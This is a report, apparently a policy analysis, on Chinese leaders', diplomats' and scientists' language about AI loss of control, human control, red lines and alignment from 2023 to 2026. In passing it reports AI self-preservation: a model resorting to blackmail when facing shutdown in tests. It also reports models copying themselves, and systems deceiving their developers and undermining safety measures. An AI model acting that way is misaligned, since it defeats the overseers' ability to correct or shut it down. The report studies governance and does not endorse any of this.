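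Zhu's larger influence may come from his work after he arrived. He set up special AGI classes at Peking University and Tsinghua in 2021, and since 2023 he has directed a national laboratory for AGI that BIGAI runs with Peking University. A grant from a state laboratory of general AI, apparently the same one, helped fund the Beijing psychologists' paper on value alignment.

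## What have Chinese leaders and diplomats said since 2023?

The Politburo promoted AGI at a meeting about the economy on 28 April 2023. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, gives an English version of the readout, which mentions AGI immediately after charging stations and power grids. In the Chinese sentence, 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险, the Politburo told officials to take the development of AGI seriously, build an environment for innovation, and take the prevention of risks seriously. It did not specify any risks. The phrase "prioritizing risk prevention" in the English version is too strong, because the Chinese uses the same verb, 重视, for both AGI and risk.

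Irene, who wrote the newsletter's item on the meeting, thought this was the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi, and Heide thought it signaled a policy shift. Lower-ranking bodies had used the term for years. The newspaper of China's top prosecutors ran an article in 2019 on the criminal responsibility of "AGI robots", and Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park" in 2021. The people using the term in 2023 ranked higher, and they used it for something they wanted China to have.

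### A stop button at the Security Council

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, was more specific about danger on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) wanted to keep the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse" (脱缰的野马 in the UN's Chinese record, a wild horse that has slipped its reins). He called on countries to prevent "risks beyond human control" (超出人类掌控的风险) and ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments" (在关键时刻人类有能力摁下停止键).

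Zhang used the word 掌控, which means having something in one's grasp, rather than 失控 ("loss of control"). He spoke of risks, rather than machines, escaping that grasp, so the phrase could cover an arms race as well as a disobedient system. His reference to a stop button is clearer. The science ministry's Ethical Norms of 2021 had given humans the right to halt an AI system, but Zhang wanted them to have the ability (有能力) to do so, without which the right is of little use. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing, as well as using, technologies that might have serious negative consequences, a request that Xi did not make in July 2026.

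The rest of the speech was more conventional. Zhang listed privacy, false information, inequality and jobs, and singled out misuse by terrorists. He called AI a double-edged sword and said that whether it is good or evil depends on how people use and regulate it. In this view the danger comes from the user, while in the image of the runaway horse it comes from the technology, and Zhang did not try to reconcile the two.

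Some of his language may come from arms control. He mentioned risks beyond human control and "autonomous machine killing" in the same sentence, and in the same debate Brazil's delegate cited "meaningful human control", a standard phrase in negotiations on autonomous weapons. China's diplomats have continued to make arms-control arguments separately. A 2025 Chinese government submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, calls for ensuring that people control the relevant weapons systems (确保由人控制相关武器系统).

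Other speakers at the 2023 meeting went further than Zhang. Mozambique's representative proposed a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence. Ecuador's representative raised the problem of alignment, which the UN's translators rendered as 对齐. Zeng Yi, who briefed the Council, warned about superintelligence (超级智能). Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights but did not use the words "alignment" or "superintelligence".

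### The initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

The Global AI Governance Initiative, issued three months later, says that organisations that research and develop AI (研发主体) should ensure that AI is always under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). In the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, this clause comes in the middle of a long sentence on these organisations' duties, which also include making AI easier to explain and predict, improving their data, and building technology that others can audit, supervise and trace. The Initiative does not mention the horse or the stop button.

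The diplomats seem to have assembled this sentence from domestic documents. The part about auditing, supervision and tracing follows the national committee's 2019 principles, and the clause on human control follows its 2021 norms. In 2021 that clause came at the end of a norm, after the rights of people who deal with AI, but in 2023 it became a duty of developers, next to explainability and predictability. The initiative opens by acknowledging risks that are hard to foresee (难以预知) and then names dangers including manipulated public opinion, terrorism, discrimination and stolen data, but it does not describe an AI that has escaped control.

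In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, alongside the United States and others. The declaration warns of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This phrase refers to both loss of control and alignment, in the sense that AI safety researchers give them.

However, Britain was the host, and a country has to accept or refuse a joint declaration as a whole. China's signature shows that it was willing to accept the word "alignment" in an English diplomatic document, but it is poor evidence that Chinese officials wanted to use the word themselves. MIRI's memo of encouraging statements from China quotes the declaration on human-centred AI and international cooperation, which China had already endorsed in its own initiative. The memo omits the phrase about alignment, which is more relevant to dating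 Chinese official language.

### What leaders asked for in 2024 and 2025

The decision of the Third Plenum, the Central Committee's meeting of July 2024, has a single clause on AI safety or security, 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish a supervision system for AI safety or security"). The clause does not mention humans or control. That November, according to MIRI, Xi publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This commitment to human control was much narrower than the one in the initiative, but more definite because it specified nuclear weapons.

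Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025. He made his best-known remarks on AI in answer to a question after his prepared address, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). In Geopolitechs' transcript, he calls the changes AI brings revolutionary, not incremental, and discusses China's gains from openness and cooperation. He compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "grey rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore.

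A Chinese speaker might well describe a car without brakes as 失控 ("out of control"), so Ding came close to the idea of loss of control. But he said that brakes let a driver feel safe going fast, and he attributed the danger to rivalry between states. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that he contrasted Ali Baba's cave with a Pandora's box of "uncontrollable risks". The two images are Ding's, but "uncontrollable risks" is the journalist's paraphrase and shouldn't count as a leader's use of the term.

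Three months later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The introduction to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* mentions Chinese superiority in AI and domestic chips before risk. Concordia AI reports that this was the first time the Chinese government had attributed "unprecedented risks and challenges" to AI. It also notes that the readout does not mention AGI or even generative AI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has seldom discussed large models in public.

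可控 ("controllable") has two meanings in the readout. In the Chinese text, Xi calls for 自主可控 ("indigenous and controllable") hardware and software directly after a passage on high-end chips. There the word concerns foreign suppliers and is not a sign of worry about AI. Later, in the passage on risk, AI itself has to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

Xi also called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Zhang had asked the Security Council for "risk warning and response mechanisms" 21 months earlier, so in this case an official raised the idea abroad before the Politburo did at home. The similar wording is only weak evidence of a connection, because Chinese officials use the same terms for floods and epidemics.

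In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should agree on a global framework for governing AI as soon as possible. The foreign ministry issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, calling for a widely recognised framework for safety governance and listing controllability among the plan's aims. That September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also called for consensus at the Security Council, to ensure that AI is "for good and for all", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

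The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, gives AI a large economic role. *全球人工智能治理趋势*, by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), cites the plan's outline for a strategy of joint innovation in models, chips, cloud computing and applications, but for rules and risks it cites Framework 2.0 from the standards committee TC260. On this account, the national plan sets out industrial policy while the committee's framework lists the dangers, much as in the years after the State Council's 2017 plan.

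### 失控 among the leaders, January to July 2026

Xi used the language of loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's *Forum* on his later speech. In March, Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, applied 失控 ("loss of control") to military AI. A journalist had asked him about reports that the American military was demanding unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used such tools against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang objected to giving algorithms power over life and death. The headline of Tencent News' bilingual text, *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, translates 防止失控 ("prevent loss of control") as "avoid technological runaway", so an English search for "loss of control" would miss it. Jiang was criticising another country's armed forces, so his remark is weak evidence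 of fear about China's own systems.

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference. According to Arcesati, this was his first appearance there in person. The government published the full text in both languages, whereas outsiders had known his fullest earlier remarks on AI only from summaries of Politburo sessions.

### The speech in Chinese and English

Xi mentions loss of control once, near the end of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). The official English version is close to the Chinese, but several differences matter.

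| Chinese | Official English | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | 及时 means "in good time", and 越 makes the need grow as AI speeds up |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | Nothing |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | 可靠 means "reliable" |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | In Chinese, development and 安全 have equal weight |
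| 塑造人工智能的价值观 | "shape the values of AI" | Nothing |
| 对接协调 | "alignment and coordination" | The Chinese concerns governments' strategies, rules and standards |

In the Chinese version, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must hold it to a beneficial direction, the more precisely they must regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (失控). Many AI safety researchers argue something similar. The English version opens with "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", which loses the link between the pace of progress and the need for these measures. Xi also spoke of improving the measures, which suggests that some already existed.

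It is unclear what might go out of control. The sentence begins with the development of AI technology (人工智能技术发展), so the natural reading may be that governments lose control of how the technology develops, which is how the State Council used "controllable" in 2017. It could also mean that an AI system stops obeying people. A passage on risk much earlier in the speech slightly favours this second reading, because Xi wants AI itself to always be under human control. But that clause comes directly after the mention of preventing abuse and malicious use, which are things that people do with AI.

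Xi also called for AI to be humanity's "trusted tool" (可信工具), shortly after asking how people should live with machines that begin to think. He compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Zhang had compared AI to a wild horse in 2023.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps "always under human control" but omits the sentence on loss of control, which contains the speech's most discussed phrase. Whoever shortened the text apparently did not consider that sentence essential. Foreign readers could easily miss it, though Xinhua's full English text includes it.

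### What analysts thought was new

Arcesati thinks this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and that he probably meant systems that misbehave. She doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as foreign AI safety researchers understand it. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech described human control more broadly, to include keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI. CCID's second kind of loss of control, in which people stop thinking for themselves, is similar.

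She does see Xi's reference to 内生和衍生风险 ("inherent and secondary risks") as one possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group also singled out the phrase. However, TC260's first Framework separated risks intrinsic to the technology from those that arise in its application, and put AI's attempts to take control from humans in the second group. If Xi's drafters sorted risks the same way, "inherent" would mean problems such as unreliable or opaque models, and loss of control would come under "secondary".

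Lu also thought the prominence of safety was new, since leaders had usually left it to the end or mentioned it only briefly. Xi made it the second of his four points. That is a change from the domestic readouts, but Zhang had also put safety and controllability second, out of five, in 2023. Lu thought the shift came about because Chinese models are now close to the best in the world, so dangers that once seemed distant now concern China's own companies.

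Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China focused more on the combination of safety and open source that Xi endorsed in his first point. She expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Safety and open source are in tension because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

MIRI offers the boldest reading, introducing the quotation in its memo by stating that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". Xi did not describe an escape, though the inference is reasonable, since calling for measures against loss of control implies that it could happen. MIRI's quotation also omits his words on beneficial development and precise regulation, which came between his remarks on the speed of AI and on loss of control.

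### One phrase in four texts

The words 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control") did not change at all between 2021 and 2026, while the documents and their authors did.

| Date | Text | Who should keep AI under control | What stands next to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical Norms, science ministry's committee | Everyone who works with AI or uses it | Rights to refuse, leave or halt a service |
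| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, foreign ministry | Research and development organisations | Explainable and predictable AI |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0, TC260 | Not specified | Threats to human survival |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech | Countries, through laws and warning systems | Abuse and malicious use |

Such exact repetition suggests that officials treat the words as an approved formula. The formula predates the alarm of 2023 and the Bletchley summit, and has moved up from one ministry's expert committee to the head of state.

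The repetition does not show that the leaders' fears grew, because an official who reuses a phrase may mean more or less by it than the last person did. Only TC260 used the phrase alongside a threat to human survival, and Xi, ten months later, used it alongside misuse. The older slogan, "safe, reliable, and controllable", also remained in use. It appears in Concordia AI's account of the April 2025 study session, and Xi used both the phrase and the slogan in 2026.

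### Abroad first, or at home first?

National leaders and diplomats first raised the general idea of human control in texts for foreigners, though the pattern differs for the word 失控 (loss of control). Zhang spoke of the stop button in July 2023, and the foreign ministry published its clause on human control that October. At home, the Politburo asked for attention to risk in 2023, the Third Plenum called for supervision in 2024, and the Politburo called for controllable AI in 2025. The UN speeches gave a more alarming picture of Beijing's views than the domestic readouts did.

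失控 ("loss of control") appeared in domestic use before Chinese leaders used it with foreign audiences. TC260 listed loss-of-control risk for Chinese companies in January 2021. Xi raised it at the Politburo session of January 2026, six months before his Shanghai speech, though he was then talking about future technologies in general. According to Lu, Xi also discussed AI safety in more substance than usual at a national science conference a few days before he addressed the foreign guests. This is evidence against the suspicion that Chinese leaders adopted the phrase only for foreign audiences. The Shanghai speech can't settle the question, because Xi was addressing Chinese and foreign audiences at once.

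### Superintelligence and alignment

The terms 超级智能 ("superintelligence") and 对齐 ("alignment") do not appear in Zhang's speech, the 2023 initiative or Xi's 2026 speech. Neither does AGI, which the Politburo named in April 2023. Alignment does appear in the Bletchley Declaration, but that text came from a British summit.

English searches for "alignment" can easily return passages that are not about aligning AI systems. Xi's "alignment and coordination" refers to governments' policies, as does "international alignment" in Concordia AI's English summary of the April 2025 session. The Chinese word for alignment, 对齐, can also be used this way. Yao and colleagues call the UN's new dialogue on AI a platform for countries to communicate and align (对齐) their policies.

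Xi came closest to the idea of alignment in his third point, where he wanted "humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值) to shape the values of AI. The 2023 initiative lists those values as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom, and requires the development of AI to conform to them. By 2026 Xi was attributing values (价值观) to AI itself, which is much closer to how engineers talk about value alignment. But the sentence appears in a passage on protecting the diversity of civilisations, not one on human control, and he was apparently worried about AI spreading one culture's values at the expense of others.

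Yao and colleagues, whose report came out for the same conference, use 价值对齐 ("value alignment") in a similar way. They argue that models trained mainly on English and a few other Western languages can hardly align with the values of the whole world. Although Xi opened the conference, their report also uses terms he avoided. One heading refers to the risk of losing control at the AGI stage, and they want countries to treat the "systemic loss of control" of highly autonomous systems as intolerable. They also discuss models that only appear aligned, citing tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of scenarios when it faced shutdown.

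## What did dialogues and joint statements with foreign experts carry?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, signed by two of China's best-known computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that people can develop superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Yao and Zhang had already been signing warnings with foreign colleagues for about two years. No known Chinese state document asks for such a prohibition, and Xi Jinping did not mention superintelligence in his speech of July 2026.

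### From a pause letter to *Science*

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi signed it. (Xi Jinping's name also appeared on an early list, as a hoax.)

That May, Chinese academics and business leaders joined scientists from other countries in signing a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, think that such signatures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. But the statement commits its signatories to very little, since people who fear that AI will disobey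 humans and people who fear that terrorists will use it could both sign.

Zeng was more specific on 18 July 2023, when he briefed the UN Security Council. In the near term, he said, AI could exploit human weaknesses that people have not learned to protect. In the long term, people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. He also wanted humans to keep every decision about nuclear weapons. Zeng spoke as an invited expert, not for China, at a meeting that Britain had organised as the Council's president that month. His briefing shows that a member of China's national committee on AI governance would say such things in public. It is poor evidence that he influenced the Chinese ambassador, who made his own remarks about a stop button at the same meeting. (An endnote by Singer and colleagues dates the briefing to October, which is three months too late.)

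*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, gave the fullest of the warnings. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan were among its co-authors, and an earlier version had come out in October 2023. The paper starts from the same problem as the 2023 Peking University survey, that training can fail and leave a system pursuing a goal nobody intended. It warns that such a system could win people's trust, acquire resources and influence important decision-makers to reach that goal, and might copy itself across servers around the world to avoid interference.

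The paper called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of ability, and for developers to present "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management posted a Chinese translation that keeps the whole argument about losing control of AI but weakens some of its recommendations. The English says governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, which the Chinese changes to "manage" (管理). The translation also omits the English version's calls for regulators to require whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

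### Tsinghua and Brookings

In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries discuss policy without formally representing their governments. Since 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, led by former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, has held one on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. In 2019 Fu led work on principles under which AI should be "safe/secure" and controllable, according to Singer and colleagues.

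These talks are mainly about weapons and military decisions, so they are a more plausible background for the November 2024 agreement that AI should not control nuclear weapons than for anything Chinese officials have written about AI escaping control. The centre's clearest contribution to the vocabulary is the glossary in which Li Qiang, the military law scholar, defined loss of control in Chinese and English.

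Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, wrote in *Foreign Policy* in 2026 about the next round of official talks between the two governments. Donald Trump and Xi had agreed to start them in May 2026, two years after the only previous session. Xiao is also a deputy head of Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, which Xue Lan directs, so some of the people who discuss weapons with Americans also discuss runaway AI.

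Most dialogues have not been about humans losing control of AI. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, only two of which focused on the safety of the most advanced systems.

### Five meetings of scientists

The best-known of these dialogues is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened its first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. The Global AI Governance Initiative was released on the day the meeting opened, so its clause on human control cannot have come from the meeting.

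| Meeting | Hosts or partners | Signatories working in mainland China | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Russell's centre at Berkeley, FAR AI, the Ditchley Foundation | 4: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 13, including Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and Yang Yaodong | Five red lines and ways to enforce them |
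| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 11, including Tang Jie of the company Zhipu AI | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15, including two from the state institute CAICT | Testing before and after release, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe |
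| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks |

The names for the first four meetings come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice meeting but is not on its list of signatories.

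The organisers published each statement in both Chinese and English. The Ditchley statement, reproduced in both languages in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), already contains most of the vocabulary this report traces. According to the statement, future systems may escape human control (脱离人类的控制), advanced AI must be aligned (对齐) with its designer's intent and with social norms and values, and systems that cross red lines (红线) must be shut down at once, along with all their copies. Two years later, TC260 used nearly the same words for escape from human control as a heading, but they are ordinary Chinese, so the similarity is weak evidence that TC260 took them from the statement.

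The term 失控 ("loss of control") appears in the Chinese account of the Venice meeting from Tsinghua AIR, the research institute Zhang Ya-Qin founded. The account, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), warns that the misuse or loss of control of AI systems could be catastrophic for all humanity.

The phrase "global public good" is easier to trace from text to text. A global public good benefits every country, but no country will supply enough of it alone. The English version of the Ditchley statement applied the phrase to AI safety, but the Chinese version had only 共同利益, "common interest". In July 2024 Xue led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the phrase was the theme of the Venice statement, and the Chinese version included it too, as 全球公共产品. This unusual phrase therefore appears in both a Chinese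 policy paper and a joint statement, and Xue, who signed in Venice, connects the two. He did not sign the Ditchley statement, but he could easily have read it.

In Shanghai the scientists concentrated on deception, citing evidence that some existing systems are able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety measures. Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, reported on the meeting for the website of the state-run newspaper Global Times. Gu told Chinese readers about loss-of-control risk (失控风险) from systems cleverer than people, and contrasted the Beijing statement's focus on misuse with the Shanghai statement's focus on alignment and control. That contrast is overdrawn, because three of the Beijing red lines concern what a system might do without anyone's permission.

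By April 2026 the emphasis had shifted again, this time to AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in both languages. The signatories expected that within a year people with very limited means would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as a later danger. Their proposals included filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the data used to train open models. The Chinese committee TC260 had already made a similar recommendation in September 2024, covering nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data.

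### The Beijing red lines

The scientists who met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 drew five lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they are:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
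- **Power seeking.** A system should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Help with weapons.** A system should not make anyone much better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** A system should not be capable of launching cyberattacks by itself that cause heavy financial losses or comparable harm.
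- **Deception.** A system should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The other lines depend on the one about deception, because a test for self-copying doesn't work if the system can hide the ability. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, whether or not the system uses it, while the line on power seeking forbids conduct. The word "unduly" in that line leaves a great deal open, since even a trading program is built to increase what its owner controls.

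To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting, repeated the demand for proof from developers and referred to the Beijing lines by name.

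On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but as the organiser it had an interest in saying so. A Financial Times article reposted by Today in the Markets described the officials' presence as tacit endorsement. They could also have attended out of politeness or curiosity about Geoffrey Hinton.

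Premier Li Qiang had discussed red lines for AI before this meeting, at Davos in January 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* summarises them as lines that AI must not cross if people are to avoid existential risks. The Ditchley statement had called for red lines three months earlier, so it may have been a source of the phrase. But Chinese officials have long used 红线 for limits of many kinds, such as the minimum area of farmland, and Wang Yanyu had asked for red lines in AI research in 2020. The link to existential risk is better evidence of the statement's influence than the term itself, provided that the summary follows Li's words closely.

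The influence is easier to see among Chinese scientists. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Their paper's title included the phrase "the self-replicating red line". Pan signed the Shanghai statement the following July.

### Did the red lines reach Framework 1.0?

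Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260 published its first catalogue of AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). One sentence in the English version lists five things that a future AI might do. If the list came through the dialogue, it should match the red lines more closely than it matches other available sources.

| Element in Framework 1.0 | Beijing red lines | Other possible sources |
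|---|---|---|
| Acquiring outside resources | No direct match; "power and influence" comes closest | Bostrom's book; a 2023 test of GPT-4; the *Science* article |
| Copying itself | Match, but without the condition about human approval | TC260's own document of February 2024; the GPT-4 test; the *Science* article |
| Becoming self-aware | No match | The 2021 Peking University paper; a Tianjin University test |
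| Seeking outside power | Match | Bostrom's book; the Tianjin test |
| Trying to seize control | Not a red line, though the preamble mentions "loss of control" | The Ditchley statement and much older writing |

Two of the five elements match, and the drafters could have found both elsewhere. Self-copying was already in TC260's technical document of February 2024, published before the scientists met. That document also mentioned deception, which is one of the red lines but does not appear in the Framework's sentence. If the drafters had been working from the red lines, they would have had to drop deception even though their own committee had listed it and the scientists had just endorsed it.

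Tests of AI models explain the first two elements of TC260's sentence at least as well. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it described an outside group's test of whether the model could do both things, copy itself and acquire resources. Self-awareness and power seeking appear together in OpenEval, a test from Tianjin University that *The State of AI Safety in China* described in May 2024. A drafter who read recent evaluations could therefore have found four of the five elements without hearing of the dialogue.

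The *Science* article matches TC260's later Framework more closely than the red lines do. It mentions acquiring resources, self-copying, influence over decision-makers and an irreversible loss of control. Self-awareness has a counterpart only in the Chinese translation. Bengio and his co-authors wrote that AI might "act and develop ideas autonomously", and the Tsinghua translator used 自主意识, "autonomous consciousness", the central term in the 2021 Peking University paper. The Framework uses a different word, 自我意识, so the translation is unlikely to be its direct source. But the translation shows how easily a Chinese writer could add consciousness to a foreign argument that did not depend on it.

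Elsewhere, Framework 1.0 shows much better evidence of borrowing, from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined a class of risky models partly by whether they could help non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction, and then by whether they could enable "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against "a wide range of potential targets". TC260's entry on dual-use technology describes non-experts who "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" such weapons, followed by cyber weapons that attack "a wide range of potential targets" by "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting". The same four verbs in the same order, followed by the same second item, are unlikely to be a coincidence. The order was public, so TC260 could have taken the wording from it without meeting any foreign experts. TC260's entry has no equivalent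 of the order's third item, the evasion of human control through deception.

The match with the dialogues is stronger on registration. The scientists had called for it at Ditchley and again in Beijing, and TC260's Framework 1.0 proposed registering systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". China already required companies to register algorithms, but mainly according to their influence on the public, so a threshold based on ability was a newer idea. American and European rules of the time also used thresholds of computing power, so the dialogues are again one of several possible sources.

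The Venice meeting can be ruled out altogether. It ended on 8 September 2024, and SESEC dates the Framework's release to the next day.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) grew out of the same circles. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes. In June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference, Max Tegmark raised the subject and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues found that over the next months several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become that institute, and that websites appeared which were presented as belonging to it. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

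CnAISDA debuted under a nearly identical name at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the debut event. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络.

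The document the association handed out in Paris contains the clearest trace of the dialogues in any text with Chinese government backing. The Beijing statement of March 2024 called for governments to have visibility into the most advanced AI within their borders, and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The association's Chinese text calls for the international community to understand the most advanced AI systems and to have 遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段, "means to stem the distribution and operation of dangerous models". The two ideas come in the same order, and the second is almost a translation. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had all signed the earlier text.

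The association's document weakened what it borrowed. Scientists in Beijing had wanted each government to be able to stop dangerous models at home, but the document gives that task to "the international community" (国际社会), which has no enforcement body. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version asks only for early warning (预警), without the thresholds that would define when a company should stop.

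### What the founders' access shows

The association's leading figures can reach officials. Xue advises the State Council, Fu is a former vice minister, and Xi praised Yao in a public letter in 2024, though for his science rather than his views on extinction. Fu said the association was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews but could not find out which department had supported it. They found no separate staff or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. They conclude that the government probably mainly wanted to take part in discussions abroad.

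They also suggest that the group may be influencing Xi, citing the warning of "unprecedented risks" at the Politburo study session of April 2025. This is possible, but the lecturer at that session was Zheng Nanning, who is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists. In July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng warned in Shanghai that AI that repeatedly improves itself could escape control. If he told the Politburo the same thing in April, the idea reached it through someone outside the dialogues. Hinton met Chinese officials privately that July, and again no public record shows what they thought of it.

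CAICT provides the best evidence of how much a signature influences the signatory's institution. Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying both signed the Shanghai statement on aligning and controlling advanced AI. Four months later, CAICT ranked the escape of a self-aware AI as a medium-to-low priority. The two positions are compatible, since someone can consider a danger both grave and distant, but CAICT did not treat the danger as urgent despite the signatures.

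### The go-betweens

The Safe AI Forum now does most of the work of inviting people to the dialogues, getting agreement on a text and translating it. Its head, Fynn Heide, was writing about Beijing's policy on AGI in 2023. In March 2026 he took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

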